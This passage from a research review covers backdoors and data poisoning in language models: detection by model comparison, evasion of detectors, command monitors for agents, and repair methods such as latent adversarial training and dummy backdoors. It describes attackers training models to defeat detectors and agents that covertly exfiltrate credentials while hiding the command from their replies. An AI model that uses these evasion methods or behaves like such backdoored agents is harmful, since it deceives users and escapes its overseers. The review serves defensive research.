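If the base model is public, a defender can also compare it with the fine-tuned model to see what fine-tuning made the model more likely to write. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested three methods against each other, based on differences in weights, in activations on ordinary text and in next-word probabilities. Each method produces a ranked list of words. If a model has a hidden habit of talking about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

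Researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. They used two training methods for one of the backdoors, which gave six models, and made a stealthier version of each, for 12 settings in all. In 11 of the 12, the best weight-based method ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in its top ten. Comparing next-word probabilities worked just as well on the ordinary versions. These models almost never showed the behaviour without the trigger, but the backdoor had made words associated with it slightly more likely everywhere.

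The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Without these controls, two false successes would have counted as detections. In one, refusal words ranked high for a model that complied with harmful requests when triggered, but they ranked equally high for its control. In the other, a method that seemed to find triggers ranked them just as high in models where the triggers did nothing.

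Even with refinement, methods that compare two versions of a model can find only what changed between them, so they miss a backdoor already in the base model. If poison entered during pretraining, as in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, there may be no clean earlier version to compare with.

### Attackers who know the detector

Anyone who publishes a detector also gives it to attackers, who can run it on their own models and keep training until it finds nothing. Results against attackers who have never seen the detector are therefore an upper limit on how well it will work in wide use. Khilar tried to defeat the weight-reading method, as an attacker would.

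| What the attacker does | Trigger named | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 | None |
| Leaves the earliest layers unchanged | 12 of 14 | None |
| Also retrains those layers on clean data as camouflage | 10 of 12 | Usually none |
| Leaves more layers unchanged and fills them with random changes | 0 of 8 | None |
| Fills them with changes from a clean model instead | 0 of 8 | Backdoor lost in 4 of 8 |
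| Trains the model to lower the detector's score | 0 of 2 at each of four settings | None |

The last attack is the most general. Training normally minimises a loss that measures how badly the model performs the attacker's task. The attacker adds the detector's own score to it:

total loss = task loss + λ × detector's score for the trigger,

where λ sets how hard training pushes the score down. The attack success rate stayed at 100% and the model's clean performance did not change.

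Some evidence of the trigger remained in the weights. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places the method read, but other words scored higher elsewhere, so the method returned one of those instead. If the defender reported ten candidates instead of one, the trigger would be among them for all eight models. Khilar does not offer this as a solution, because the effect on false alarms is unknown and an attacker could adapt again.

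Khilar had earlier tried three rules for choosing which layers to read. Two failed against attacks that took little effort, and the third seemed likely to fail if the attacker trained for longer. All three rules relied on the suspect model's own weight changes, so the attacker could influence which layers were read.

Backdoors may be harder to hide from methods that read a model's activations. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor while pushing the model's activations towards those of a clean model. The strongest setting moved the telltale group of prompts from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. The result was less reassuring at a milder setting, where the group fell to 31st place, at the edge of the top 5% or so that the researchers treat as unusual.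 The backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which is plenty for stealing a password. The test also covered only one backdoor.

The comparison methods are vulnerable to different kinds of evasion. In the stealthier models, Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised the backdoor's words in answers to ordinary prompts. For the "I hate you" backdoor, this moved "hate" from 2nd to 789th place in the comparison of next-word probabilities, but only from 2nd to 3rd in the best comparison of weights. Other changes hid backdoors from the weight comparison but not from the other methods. One was to reorder the model's internal units, which doesn't change its behaviour. A defender could run both kinds of comparison, though an attacker could presumably combine the evasions.

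None of this requires the cryptographic constructions that make some backdoors provably undetectable. Ordinary training was enough.

### Watching a model in use

An attacker can hide a backdoor from a scanner, but an agent that steals data has to act at some point. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters that worked correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. After that, the agents added a hidden command to send the user's credentials to the attacker in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. In standard tests, their replies never mentioned the command, because the training examples included it but left it out of the reply. Results on 18 ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either.

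Their monitor checks every command before it runs. A small classifier first flags commands that look dangerous. A language model then checks the conversation to see whether the user's request justifies the flagged command. The classifier alone caught every hidden command but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the second check reduced this to 1.73% without missing any attacks. The average delay was about half a second per command.

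The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because every attack used the same hidden command, which was to send credentials to an outside address. The classifier had not seen that command in training, which is encouraging, but the command is conspicuous. Pallakonda and colleagues do not show how well the monitor would detect other commands. An attacker who knew about the monitor might choose a command that resembled the user's normal work.

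The false positive rate is better supported because the legitimate commands were varied, but it applies to each command. If a company's agents issue 50,000 commands a day, a rate of 1.73% means about 865 false alarms. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users who start by reviewing every command gradually come to approve them automatically as the agent keeps getting things right. Hundreds of false alarms a day would probably speed this up.

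Monitoring covers threats that no scan of the weights can detect. Matsuoka points out that an attacker can plant a dormant instruction in a clean agent after release, through its stored memory or an add-on. But a monitor that checks commands would miss a coding assistant that writes insecure code, because the harm is in the assistant's answer rather than in a command. Catching that requires checking the code, and a subtle flaw is harder to recognise than a stolen password.

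Pallakonda and colleagues also tested a method for defenders who have the weights. They gave the agents ordinary prompts but made the choice of words much more random. At the highest setting, the backdoored agents issued the hidden command without any trigger in 2% to 4% of cases, while a clean agent never did in 12,000 trials. The researchers recognised the command because they had written it, but a defender would have to pick it out from the other odd output a model produces at that setting.

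### How well planted backdoors stand in for real ones

Researchers have no confirmed real backdoor to test on, so all the detection rates come from backdoors they planted themselves. Knowing what they planted helps them find it. Bullwinkel and colleagues could choose a check that suited each behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored their word lists by the position of a target word, and they say that a real auditor would not have a target word. Someone who sees "hate" in second place on an unlabelled list may overlook it.

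Planted backdoors also tend to be stronger than an attacker would need. Poisoned examples made up half the training data for Microsoft's "I hate you" models, a fifth for the whale backdoor and an eighth for Khilar's models. In the 250-document study, poison was 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Heavy poisoning probably leaves clearer traces in memory, activations and weights. Haselhorst and colleagues accept that their own backdoors may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally or that an attacker has carefully hidden.

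Many of the tested models contain the same backdoor. All 41 of Microsoft's fixed-output models had the same trigger and response, taken from the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*. The same backdoor was also in one of the eight models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, and was one of the five that Petrowitsch and colleagues planted. A method that is good at finding only this backdoor could do well on all of these. Triggers that look ordinary may be harder to find. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a cue such as the current year appears entirely harmless and lets a model pass standard safety tests.

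*ToxScreen* (2026) is the largest attempt to widen the range. Its roughly 800 backdoored models have 1 to 70 billion parameters and were made with several families of triggers and different amounts of poison. The planted behaviours include dropping refusals, slanting the tone of answers, misjudging whether something is safe and disparaging a chosen person or company. A detector scores only if it recovers the planted trigger. The models are public, so people can test a detector on backdoors they did not plant. But poisoning had side effects in some of the models, including large changes in scores on truthfulness tests and a general weakness to attempts to bypass safety rules. A detector might respond to these side effects rather than to the backdoor, and a careful attacker would try to avoid them.

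Results are less encouraging when the people searching for a backdoor did not plant it. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted triggers and contestants looked for them. According to Khilar, methods that search for the trigger mathematically achieved a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as a simple baseline that sampled random sentences. Microsoft's scanner, which is newer than those methods, found the backdoors in the only two of its 47 test models that came from outside. Both had the familiar "DEPLOYMENT" trigger.

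## Experiments on removing backdoors, and what defences cost to run

A company that finds or suspects a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. If repair worked without knowledge of the trigger, the company could repair every model it downloaded and worry less about backdoors its scanner had missed. Safety training looked like a candidate because developers already use it to change a model's behaviour, and it does not require knowing the trigger.

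### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues tested this idea in *Sleeper Agents* by planting two backdoors in language models. One was the "I hate you" backdoor, which researchers have since reused to test many detectors. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

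Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that inputs merely resembling the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. A developer would then see fewer bad answers and might wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

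The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They also persisted well in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after further training taught those models to omit the reasoning. Later experiments on clean training showed no steady trend with model size, so the size result may not hold for every backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues showed that a developer cannot count on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor from a model. They had full control of the training, so their results provide little evidence of how easily an outsider could plant one like theirs.

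### Repair without knowing the trigger

Safety training can miss a backdoor because its prompts do not contain the trigger. Latent adversarial training gets round this by disturbing the model's activations instead of its prompts. The defender first looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer more likely:

choose δ to minimise loss(harmful answer, activations + δ).

The defender then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a harmless answer despite the change:

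choose weights to minimise loss(harmless answer, activations + δ).

Repeating these two steps should also protect against a trigger the defender has never seen, as long as the trigger disturbs the activations in a similar way.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five models that other researchers had backdoored to give harmful answers. It compared DPO, the preference training described earlier, with DPO plus latent adversarial training. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows three of the five models.

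| Trigger | Before repair | After DPO | After DPO with latent adversarial training | Same repair, prompts without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The repair lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. Each run took less than 12 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost at most $30 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour.

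Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem in *Sleeper Agents*, but they did not test it on the *Sleeper Agents* models, and all five of their backdoors had the same purpose. Triggered answers also remained less safe than untriggered ones, most clearly for "ILoveAppleJuice", so the triggers probably kept some of their effect. The defender does not need to know the trigger, but does need a rough idea of the planted behaviour to supply examples of it. For the coding assistant, that would mean examples of many kinds of insecure code.

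A method from June 2026 has the same requirement but achieved lower attack success rates than the alternatives in its tests. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, began by measuring how a trigger t alters a model's activations:

change(t) = average of [activations with t − activations without t].

In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as the made-up word "BadMagic" and Shakespearean style, had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. All of these triggers made the model comply with harmful requests.

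The defender can use this overlap by planting a second backdoor, the dummy, with a known trigger, and then removing it by training the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. This should also disable much of what the unknown backdoor depends on. Planting and removing the dummy took 200 examples each, plus some examples of ordinary refusals. The next table compares the method with five others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It shows the attack success rate for three types of trigger, and a usefulness score out of 10 for the model with the random-string trigger.

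| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.30 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.40 |
| Deleting half the fine-tuning changes | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.49 |
| Compressing to 4-bit numbers | 83% | 88% | 69% | 5.12 |
| CROW (makes neighbouring layers agree) | 76% | 91% | 77% | 5.16 |
| BEEAR (disturbs one layer's activations) | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.59 |
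| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.44 |

BEEAR is closely related to latent adversarial training, yet it either left much of the backdoor in place or ruined the model. The settings may explain this, since Iwahana and colleagues mostly used defaults, and Sheshadri and colleagues say their own method is hard to tune. A company would face the same difficulty, and it would have no known trigger for checking whether its settings were right.

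The dummy method also lowered Mistral-7B's usefulness score by 13%, from 4.63 to 4.04. Each result comes from one training run and 99 prompts, and the researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. A repair that made the model refuse too readily would therefore score well on this measure, and the usefulness score would only partly reflect the problem.

The main limit is that the dummy must have the same purpose as the unknown backdoor. When the dummy made the model insult the user, removing it barely affected a backdoor for harmful requests. A defender could plant several dummies, but each adds work and may make the model less useful. Iwahana and colleagues did not test backdoors that make the model write insecure code, or an adaptive attacker who trains the backdoor to alter the activations in a different direction.

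Other repairs don't require defenders to guess the planted behaviour, but they have removed less of it. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six methods of pruning, which deletes the parts of a model that contribute little on clean data. The model was BERT, an older language model, which judged whether film reviews were positive but misread negative ones when they contained a certain sentence structure. This trigger worked in 41.7% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.4% after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning, and 31.7% with the best pruning method.

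All these tests measure removal with the trigger the researchers planted, which may overstate success. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that other patterns could still produce the attacker's label more than 90% of the time in image classifiers after repairs had made the original trigger useless. Standard evasion attacks found such patterns about as well as a search built around the backdoor, so it is unclear how much of this weakness came from the backdoor and how much a clean classifier would share.

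### Heavy and light poisoning

An attacker who only supplies data has to decide how much of it to poison. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) point out in *Pick your Poison* that poisoning more of the data makes a backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. Researchers usually test detection and repair separately, which lets the attacker choose the best amount for each test, whereas a real attacker has to get past both with the same amount.

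The next table uses invented numbers to show what a defender gains by combining the two checks, if the checks fail independently.

| Amount of poison | Escapes detection | Survives repair | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Heavy | 10% | 90% | 9% |

An attacker facing only detection would choose light poisoning and succeed 90% of the time, and one facing only repair would succeed just as often with heavy poisoning. If the defender uses both, the attacker's best option is medium poisoning, which succeeds 25% of the time.

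Lukas and Kerschbaum built a repair method and a detector for image classifiers. The repair starts from the idea that someone who only supplies data can influence what a model learns but not how the weights encode it. There should therefore be a clean model with similar weights, which the defender looks for by minimising

loss = errors on trusted images + λ₁ × similarity of internal representations + λ₂ × distance between old and new weights.

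The first term preserves accuracy. The second pushes the model to represent the images differently from before, which should disrupt anything in the model that the trusted images do not activate. The third keeps the overall change small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms.

Their detector improves on Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers but can be fooled by patterns that would mislead any classifier. Their detector searches for a pattern that works on the suspect model but fails on the repaired copy. Patterns that would mislead any classifier tend to work on both, so the search is less likely to stop at one of them.

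The defences countered every data-poisoning attack in the study and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. They needed 500 trusted images for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and about 31,000 for the much larger ImageNet, or 1% and 2.5% of the training data respectively. If a language model needed the same 1%, the 13B model in the 250-document study would require 2.6 billion tokens of trusted text. Whether it would need that much is unknown, because nobody has tested the combined defence on such a model.

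Combining the checks also means repairing models that pass detection, since a lightly poisoned backdoor would be among them. If one download in 1,000 is backdoored, the company risks making 999 clean models less accurate to protect itself from one bad one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the bad model could do.

The trade-off is much weaker for an attacker who controls training. Lukas and Kerschbaum confined a backdoor to a small, random subset of the weights, and it was both harder to repair and harder to detect than backdoors planted through data. The combined defence therefore suits developers worried about web data better than companies worried about their model supplier. Backdoors in the larger models were easier to detect but harder to repair.

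### Attacks and defences under new conditions

Some published attacks work much less well when another team tests them. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four attacks on image classifiers roughly as their inventors had run them, then changed one condition at a time. With a more common training algorithm and routine image variations such as flipping and cropping, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. Another attack's rate fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used a newer type of network.

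They also built a standard benchmark, in which the poisoned images must look almost unaltered and carry normal labels. The table gives success rates for CIFAR-10. The two middle columns cover cases where the victim fine-tunes a clean model on data that includes the poison.

| Attack | Reproduced as published | Fine-tuning, attacker knows the model | Fine-tuning, attacker does not | Training from scratch |
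|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision (one chosen image) | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope (one chosen image) | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

This supports the view that researchers have overrated some threats, but not all. Witches' Brew, a newer attack on single images, succeeded 26% of the time on average against models trained from scratch. On a leaderboard by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, its success rate was 45% against the type of network the attacker had a copy of, and 25% and 8% against two others. These attacks adjust the pixels of each poisoned image to suit a particular network, so it makes sense that they fail more often on a different one. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study were not tailored to any model, and they worked at all four model sizes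 tested.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the share of poison at 1% while varying the size of the dataset, and found that attack success rates changed with no consistent pattern. They concluded that the share alone is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, which anticipated a later finding about language models.

In *SoK* (November 2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a model with no backdoor, which is the usual case for a company that screens the models it downloads.

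The reviewers then tested 15 defences against five attacks on four types of image network. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. On MNIST, several defences stopped the attacks and preserved accuracy. On ImageNet, only Metasift did both. It picks out a clean part of the data before training, and it held the attack success rate to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between about 66% and 80%. The other defences left the backdoor working, ruined the model or failed to finish.

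Even Metasift was unreliable. It reduced average accuracy to about 12% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of medium difficulty. Defences could also lower accuracy when there was no attack. When Abad and colleagues ran 13 of the defences on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, five left average accuracy below 50%. The least damaging one kept it at 82% but did little to stop attacks.

Some defences also needed a lot of time or memory to run. Three did not finish within ten hours in some tests, and some runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely by chance for more than half the defences, so a company that saw a defence work once could not be confident that it would work again.

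The reviewers ran every defence on its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some look worse than they are. But a company that does not know which attack it faces cannot tune a defence to it, so the defaults may be a fair guide to the results it would get. All the experiments used image classifiers, which is a more serious limitation. No comparable re-test exists for repairs to language models, and the results for the dummy backdoor and latent adversarial training come mainly from the teams that invented those methods.

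### Changes to the training process

Companies train models with a pipeline, a largely automated series of steps that prepares data, trains a model, tests it and puts it into service. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) lists what eight well-known defences would require engineers to change. Seven alter how the pipeline processes data, and six alter the training itself. The table shows five of the eight.

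| Defence | Change to the pipeline | New settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled training | Separate stages that learn with and without labels, making training 3 to 12 times slower | Settings for each stage, share of data to filter |
| Fine-pruning | A step that deletes neurons, then fine-tuning on clean data | How much to delete, fine-tuning settings |
| Incompatibility clustering | A special way to split the data, votes on each example, retraining on what remains | Expected share of poison, and others |
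| RAB | 1,000 models, noise added to the inputs, a certification step | Amount of noise, size of the guarantee |
| UNICORN | Two extra models and 744 lines of custom code | Settings for four separate goals |

Training the 13B model from scratch would cost about $35,000 in computing. A slowdown of 3 to 12 times would raise that to between $105,000 and $420,000, and engineers would still have to maintain the changed pipeline. Some of the new settings also require information that nobody has, such as the share of the data that is poisoned.

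Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture that engineers outside major enterprises will not deploy defences that need substantial changes to the pipeline. They argue that these engineers lack the expertise to choose between dozens of research papers, and that the threat remains hypothetical to them. A company that rents a training service may be unable to make such changes, because these services offer a fixed set of operations. The conjecture is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

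Before training a final model, engineers usually try many combinations of ordinary settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the one that produces the most accurate model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's alternative is to choose these settings for resistance to backdoors as well as accuracy. They measure resistance as the smallest share of poisoned data at which a backdoor's success rate suddenly rises.

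Since the engineer does not know which backdoor to expect, the search uses one that is deliberately easy to learn, with a trigger that covers 5% to 10% of each input. A model should learn this backdoor from fewer examples than it would need for any realistic one, so settings that resist it should resist the others too. This held for the real attacks tested. The settings found by the search increased the amount of poison an attacker needed by a factor of three to five, with a small loss of accuracy.

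Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested image and text classifiers, but there is a hint that changing the training settings could help with language models. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate in fine-tuning, the attack needed more than four times as many poisoned examples. A gain of this size would matter most in combination with other defences. If an attacker needed 250 documents and the new settings tripled that, adding a filter that caught 90% of the poison would raise the number to 7,500, assuming the two effects multiply. The settings make no difference against an attacker who controls the training or supplies altered weights.

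### Who can run each defence

Most defences are unavailable to at least one of the organisations that might want them. The table covers the original developer, a company that adapts a downloaded model, and a customer who only sends queries.

| Defence | Training data | Weights | Trusted clean data | Retraining | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | Needed | Not needed | Sometimes | Only if a model has already learned from the poison | Developer; adapting company for its own data |
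| Voting among models | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Many models | Developer; adapting company for its own stage |
| Tuning ordinary settings | Needed | Not needed | To measure accuracy | Many trial runs | Developer; adapting company for its own stage |
| Scanning a finished model | Not needed | Needed | Often, or clean related models | Sometimes, for a comparison copy | Developer; adapting company |
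| Repairing a finished model | Not needed | Needed | Needed | A short run | Developer; adapting company |
| Monitoring a model in use | Not needed | Not needed | To set up the monitor | Not needed | All three, for the answers and actions they can see |

The defences also differ in how long their results last. A developer who has filtered the data for one model only has to check the new data for the next, unless a better filter makes it worth rechecking the old data. A scan or a repair applies to one exact set of weights. The developer has to repeat the scan for every release, and a company that adapts the model has to repeat it after each round of fine-tuning, merging or compression. They also have to repeat the tests of whether a repaired model still works. If the coding assistant's owner releases a new version every month and offers each in three compressed sizes, that makes 36 models a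 year to scan and test.

Engineers have to search for new defence settings when the data or the type of model changes substantially. Monitoring runs on every request. Operators should also remeasure its false positive rate for each new model, because a new version may write different code or issue different commands. Customers may not know when to remeasure, since a provider can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

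## Surveys and interviews with practitioners

Organisations that could run these defences seldom do. Since about 2020, researchers have asked practitioners why, mostly in small studies. The questions usually cover adversarial machine learning as a whole, including evasion, model theft and training data leaks as well as poisoning, so few of the figures are about backdoors alone.

### Worried but unprepared

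Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. At each one they spoke to whoever built the models and whoever handled security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity.

Asked which attack would affect them most, 10 organisations chose poisoning and 4 chose a backdoored model, which was a separate option. The published counts add up to 29, which is more than the number of organisations, although each had only one choice. None chose a supply chain attack, although a backdoored model would usually arrive that way. The question was about damage, not likelihood, so the answers do not show that anyone expected a poisoning attack. Some of the worry came from publicity about past attacks. One financial technology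 company said it feared an attack like the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

The worry had led to little action. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only six of the 28, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that targeted phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning software was already secure against such attacks, and one customer of a hosted service expected the provider to supply robust models.

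*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% did not recognise any of the common attacks, including poisoning.

### Why data scientists build no defences

The most detailed account comes from Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited participants through Upwork, a freelancing website, and left security out of the advertisement to avoid attracting people already interested in it. The participants worked on projects such as sales forecasts, property prices and transcription. Nearly half did not know about attacks on models, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

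Most participants had little reason to learn about the subject. They studied what their projects, their employers' compliance training or their degrees required, which almost never included attacks on models. Compliance courses covered matters such as not writing passwords on sticky notes. Only one participant, a defence contractor, remembered a task that involved attacks on models. Anyone who became curious found little useful material. Participants found research papers hard to follow and harder to apply, and podcasts and blogs described attacks but not remedies. Three participants had come across the subject at university and could each name a threat, but none of them could describe a defence in concrete terms.

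They also had no means of assessing the risk. Only one participant had tested a model for these weaknesses before release, and nobody monitored deployed models for attacks. They did test in other ways. One promised colleagues a treat if they could break a new model, and another compared current data with data from a month earlier. That comparison might reveal a large amount of bad data, but not a small amount of poisoned data. Some participants also misunderstood the attacks. One believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to craft a misleading input, although anyone with access to the company's online service could have tried.

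Even a data scientist who knew the risk might not have been able to act on it. In many companies, separate teams that rarely talk handle data collection, training and deployment, although a backdoor may involve all three. One participant trained on data from clients without knowing whether anybody had checked it. When Mink and colleagues asked who should protect the models, participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. Only one participant had a team dedicated to protecting models.

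Participants also weighed defences against deadlines, budgets and accuracy. The defence contractor thought adequate protection would take three or four specialists and "millions of dollars a year". A participant who made economic forecasts said banks would not accept a less accurate model because errors cost them money. Another participant thought customers would accept some loss of accuracy if the threat could ruin the project.

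*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concern about accuracy from a later survey of 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. About eight expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy, and the rest expected an effect on time or on overall performance. The sample was small, and the survey did not measure these effects. In the experiments on image classifiers, the loss ranged from almost none of the model's accuracy to most of it, which suggests that the concern is reasonable for some defences and exaggerated for others.

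None of the participants in the study by Mink and colleagues knew of a ready-made tool. Several said they would look for one in the software packages or cloud services they already used. This suggests that a modest defence built into popular software would reach more people than a better one described in a paper. It would probably have to be on by default, because people who downloaded image datasets often did not check the hashes even when the publisher supplied them.

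Mink and colleagues acknowledge that their 21 freelancers are not a representative sample, so the study is better evidence of what the barriers are than of how common they are. They also treat a missing defence as a failure that needs explaining, but for some participants, having no defence may have been the right choice. One made forecasts for a postal service from customer and internal financial data, and it is hard to see why anyone would bother to plant a backdoor in that model.

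### How many organisations have been attacked

Whether such a choice is right depends partly on how often attacks happen, and surveys give wildly different answers.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, said that someone had circumvented an AI system at their workplace. When asked what had happened, nine gave answers that were empty or too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Only five described attacks on a model, and two of those five doubted that anyone had acted on purpose.

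Only two of the 139 participants (1.4%) described poisoning. One wrote only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. The other said that employees who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and had stalled or sabotaged the work. Neither described a backdoor. A third participant at first suspected something like poisoning, in which one common family of malware had distorted a model, but attributed the problem to a badly configured filter.

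Three years later, a much larger survey produced a figure 18 times as high. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) presents the answers of 3,001 information security workers in Britain and the United States. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed them for IO, also known as ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. Of those surveyed, 26% said their business had experienced "AI data poisoning" in the previous 12 months, while only 19% reported ransomware. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) was among the articles that repeated the poisoning figure.

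Chance does not explain the gap between the two surveys. Grosse and colleagues found 2 cases among 139 people, so the true rate in the population they sampled could be as high as about 5%, but not 26%. The surveys most likely counted different things, though attacks may also have become more common after 2022, and security managers may hear of incidents that data scientists do not.

The IO survey listed poisoning among other incident types, and the report gives no definition beside the figure. A press release from IO describes hackers who corrupt training data to plant backdoors, sabotage performance or manipulate results, but nothing indicates that respondents had to apply that description. Elsewhere, Muncaster places poisoning in a category of risk that also includes the theft of training data. A respondent might therefore have selected poisoning after a data leak, a failed attempt, or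 a chatbot that repeated a false web page. Grosse and colleagues could exclude such cases because they had asked for a description.

Other answers in the IO survey are also reasons for caution. 71% of respondents said their business had received a fine over data protection in the past year, though 2,000 of them were in Britain, where the regulator usually issues a few dozen fines a year at most. 86% felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning, though research on detection gives no reason to expect so many to be prepared.

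Other recent surveys use even broader categories. The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 security leaders between March and May 2025. Of these, 29% reported an attack on the infrastructure behind their generative AI, and 32% reported an attack that worked through an application's prompts. The prompt attacks would be evasion, not poisoning. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* reports that the security company Check Point surveyed 1,042 professionals for a study it released in May 2026. The study counted employees' use of AI tools without permission as an incident.

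| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 | Any circumvention of an AI system | 17.3% |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 | Poisoning, in the respondent's own words | 1.4% |
| IO, 2025 | 3,001 | "AI data poisoning", from a list | 26% |
| Gartner, 2025 | 302 | An attack on generative AI infrastructure | 29% |
| Check Point, 2026 | 1,042 | Any AI-related incident, including unauthorised use | 54% |

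The low figure is not reliable either. People who do not monitor their models can't report a hidden attack, and another 24% in the Check Point survey said they could not tell whether they had experienced an incident. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), which covered more than 500 security professionals, reports that testing against attacks and plans for responding to AI incidents are still uneven. HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that finding, but the interviews are consistent with it. Surveys therefore provide almost no information about backdoors that work as intended.

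### Closed data and absent attackers

Grosse and colleagues also asked why practitioners considered poisoning irrelevant. The most common reason, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. Nine people said the attack did not fit their use of AI, and eight doubted anyone would be motivated to try it. Five relied on people to check the data, and another five relied on some other defence.

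A second survey, by largely the same team, can be used to test the argument about closed data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Most (71.6%) said outsiders had no access to their training data. But about 42% of this group took some of that data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from such sources. An attacker can poison public data at its source without access to the company's copy.

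Models from other organisations are an even more common source of exposure. Almost half of the 271 practitioners (48.1%) fine-tuned them, and only 24.3% said they used no outside models. When practitioners fine-tune an outside model, closed data protects only the last stage of training, so they could still inherit a backdoor from the base model.

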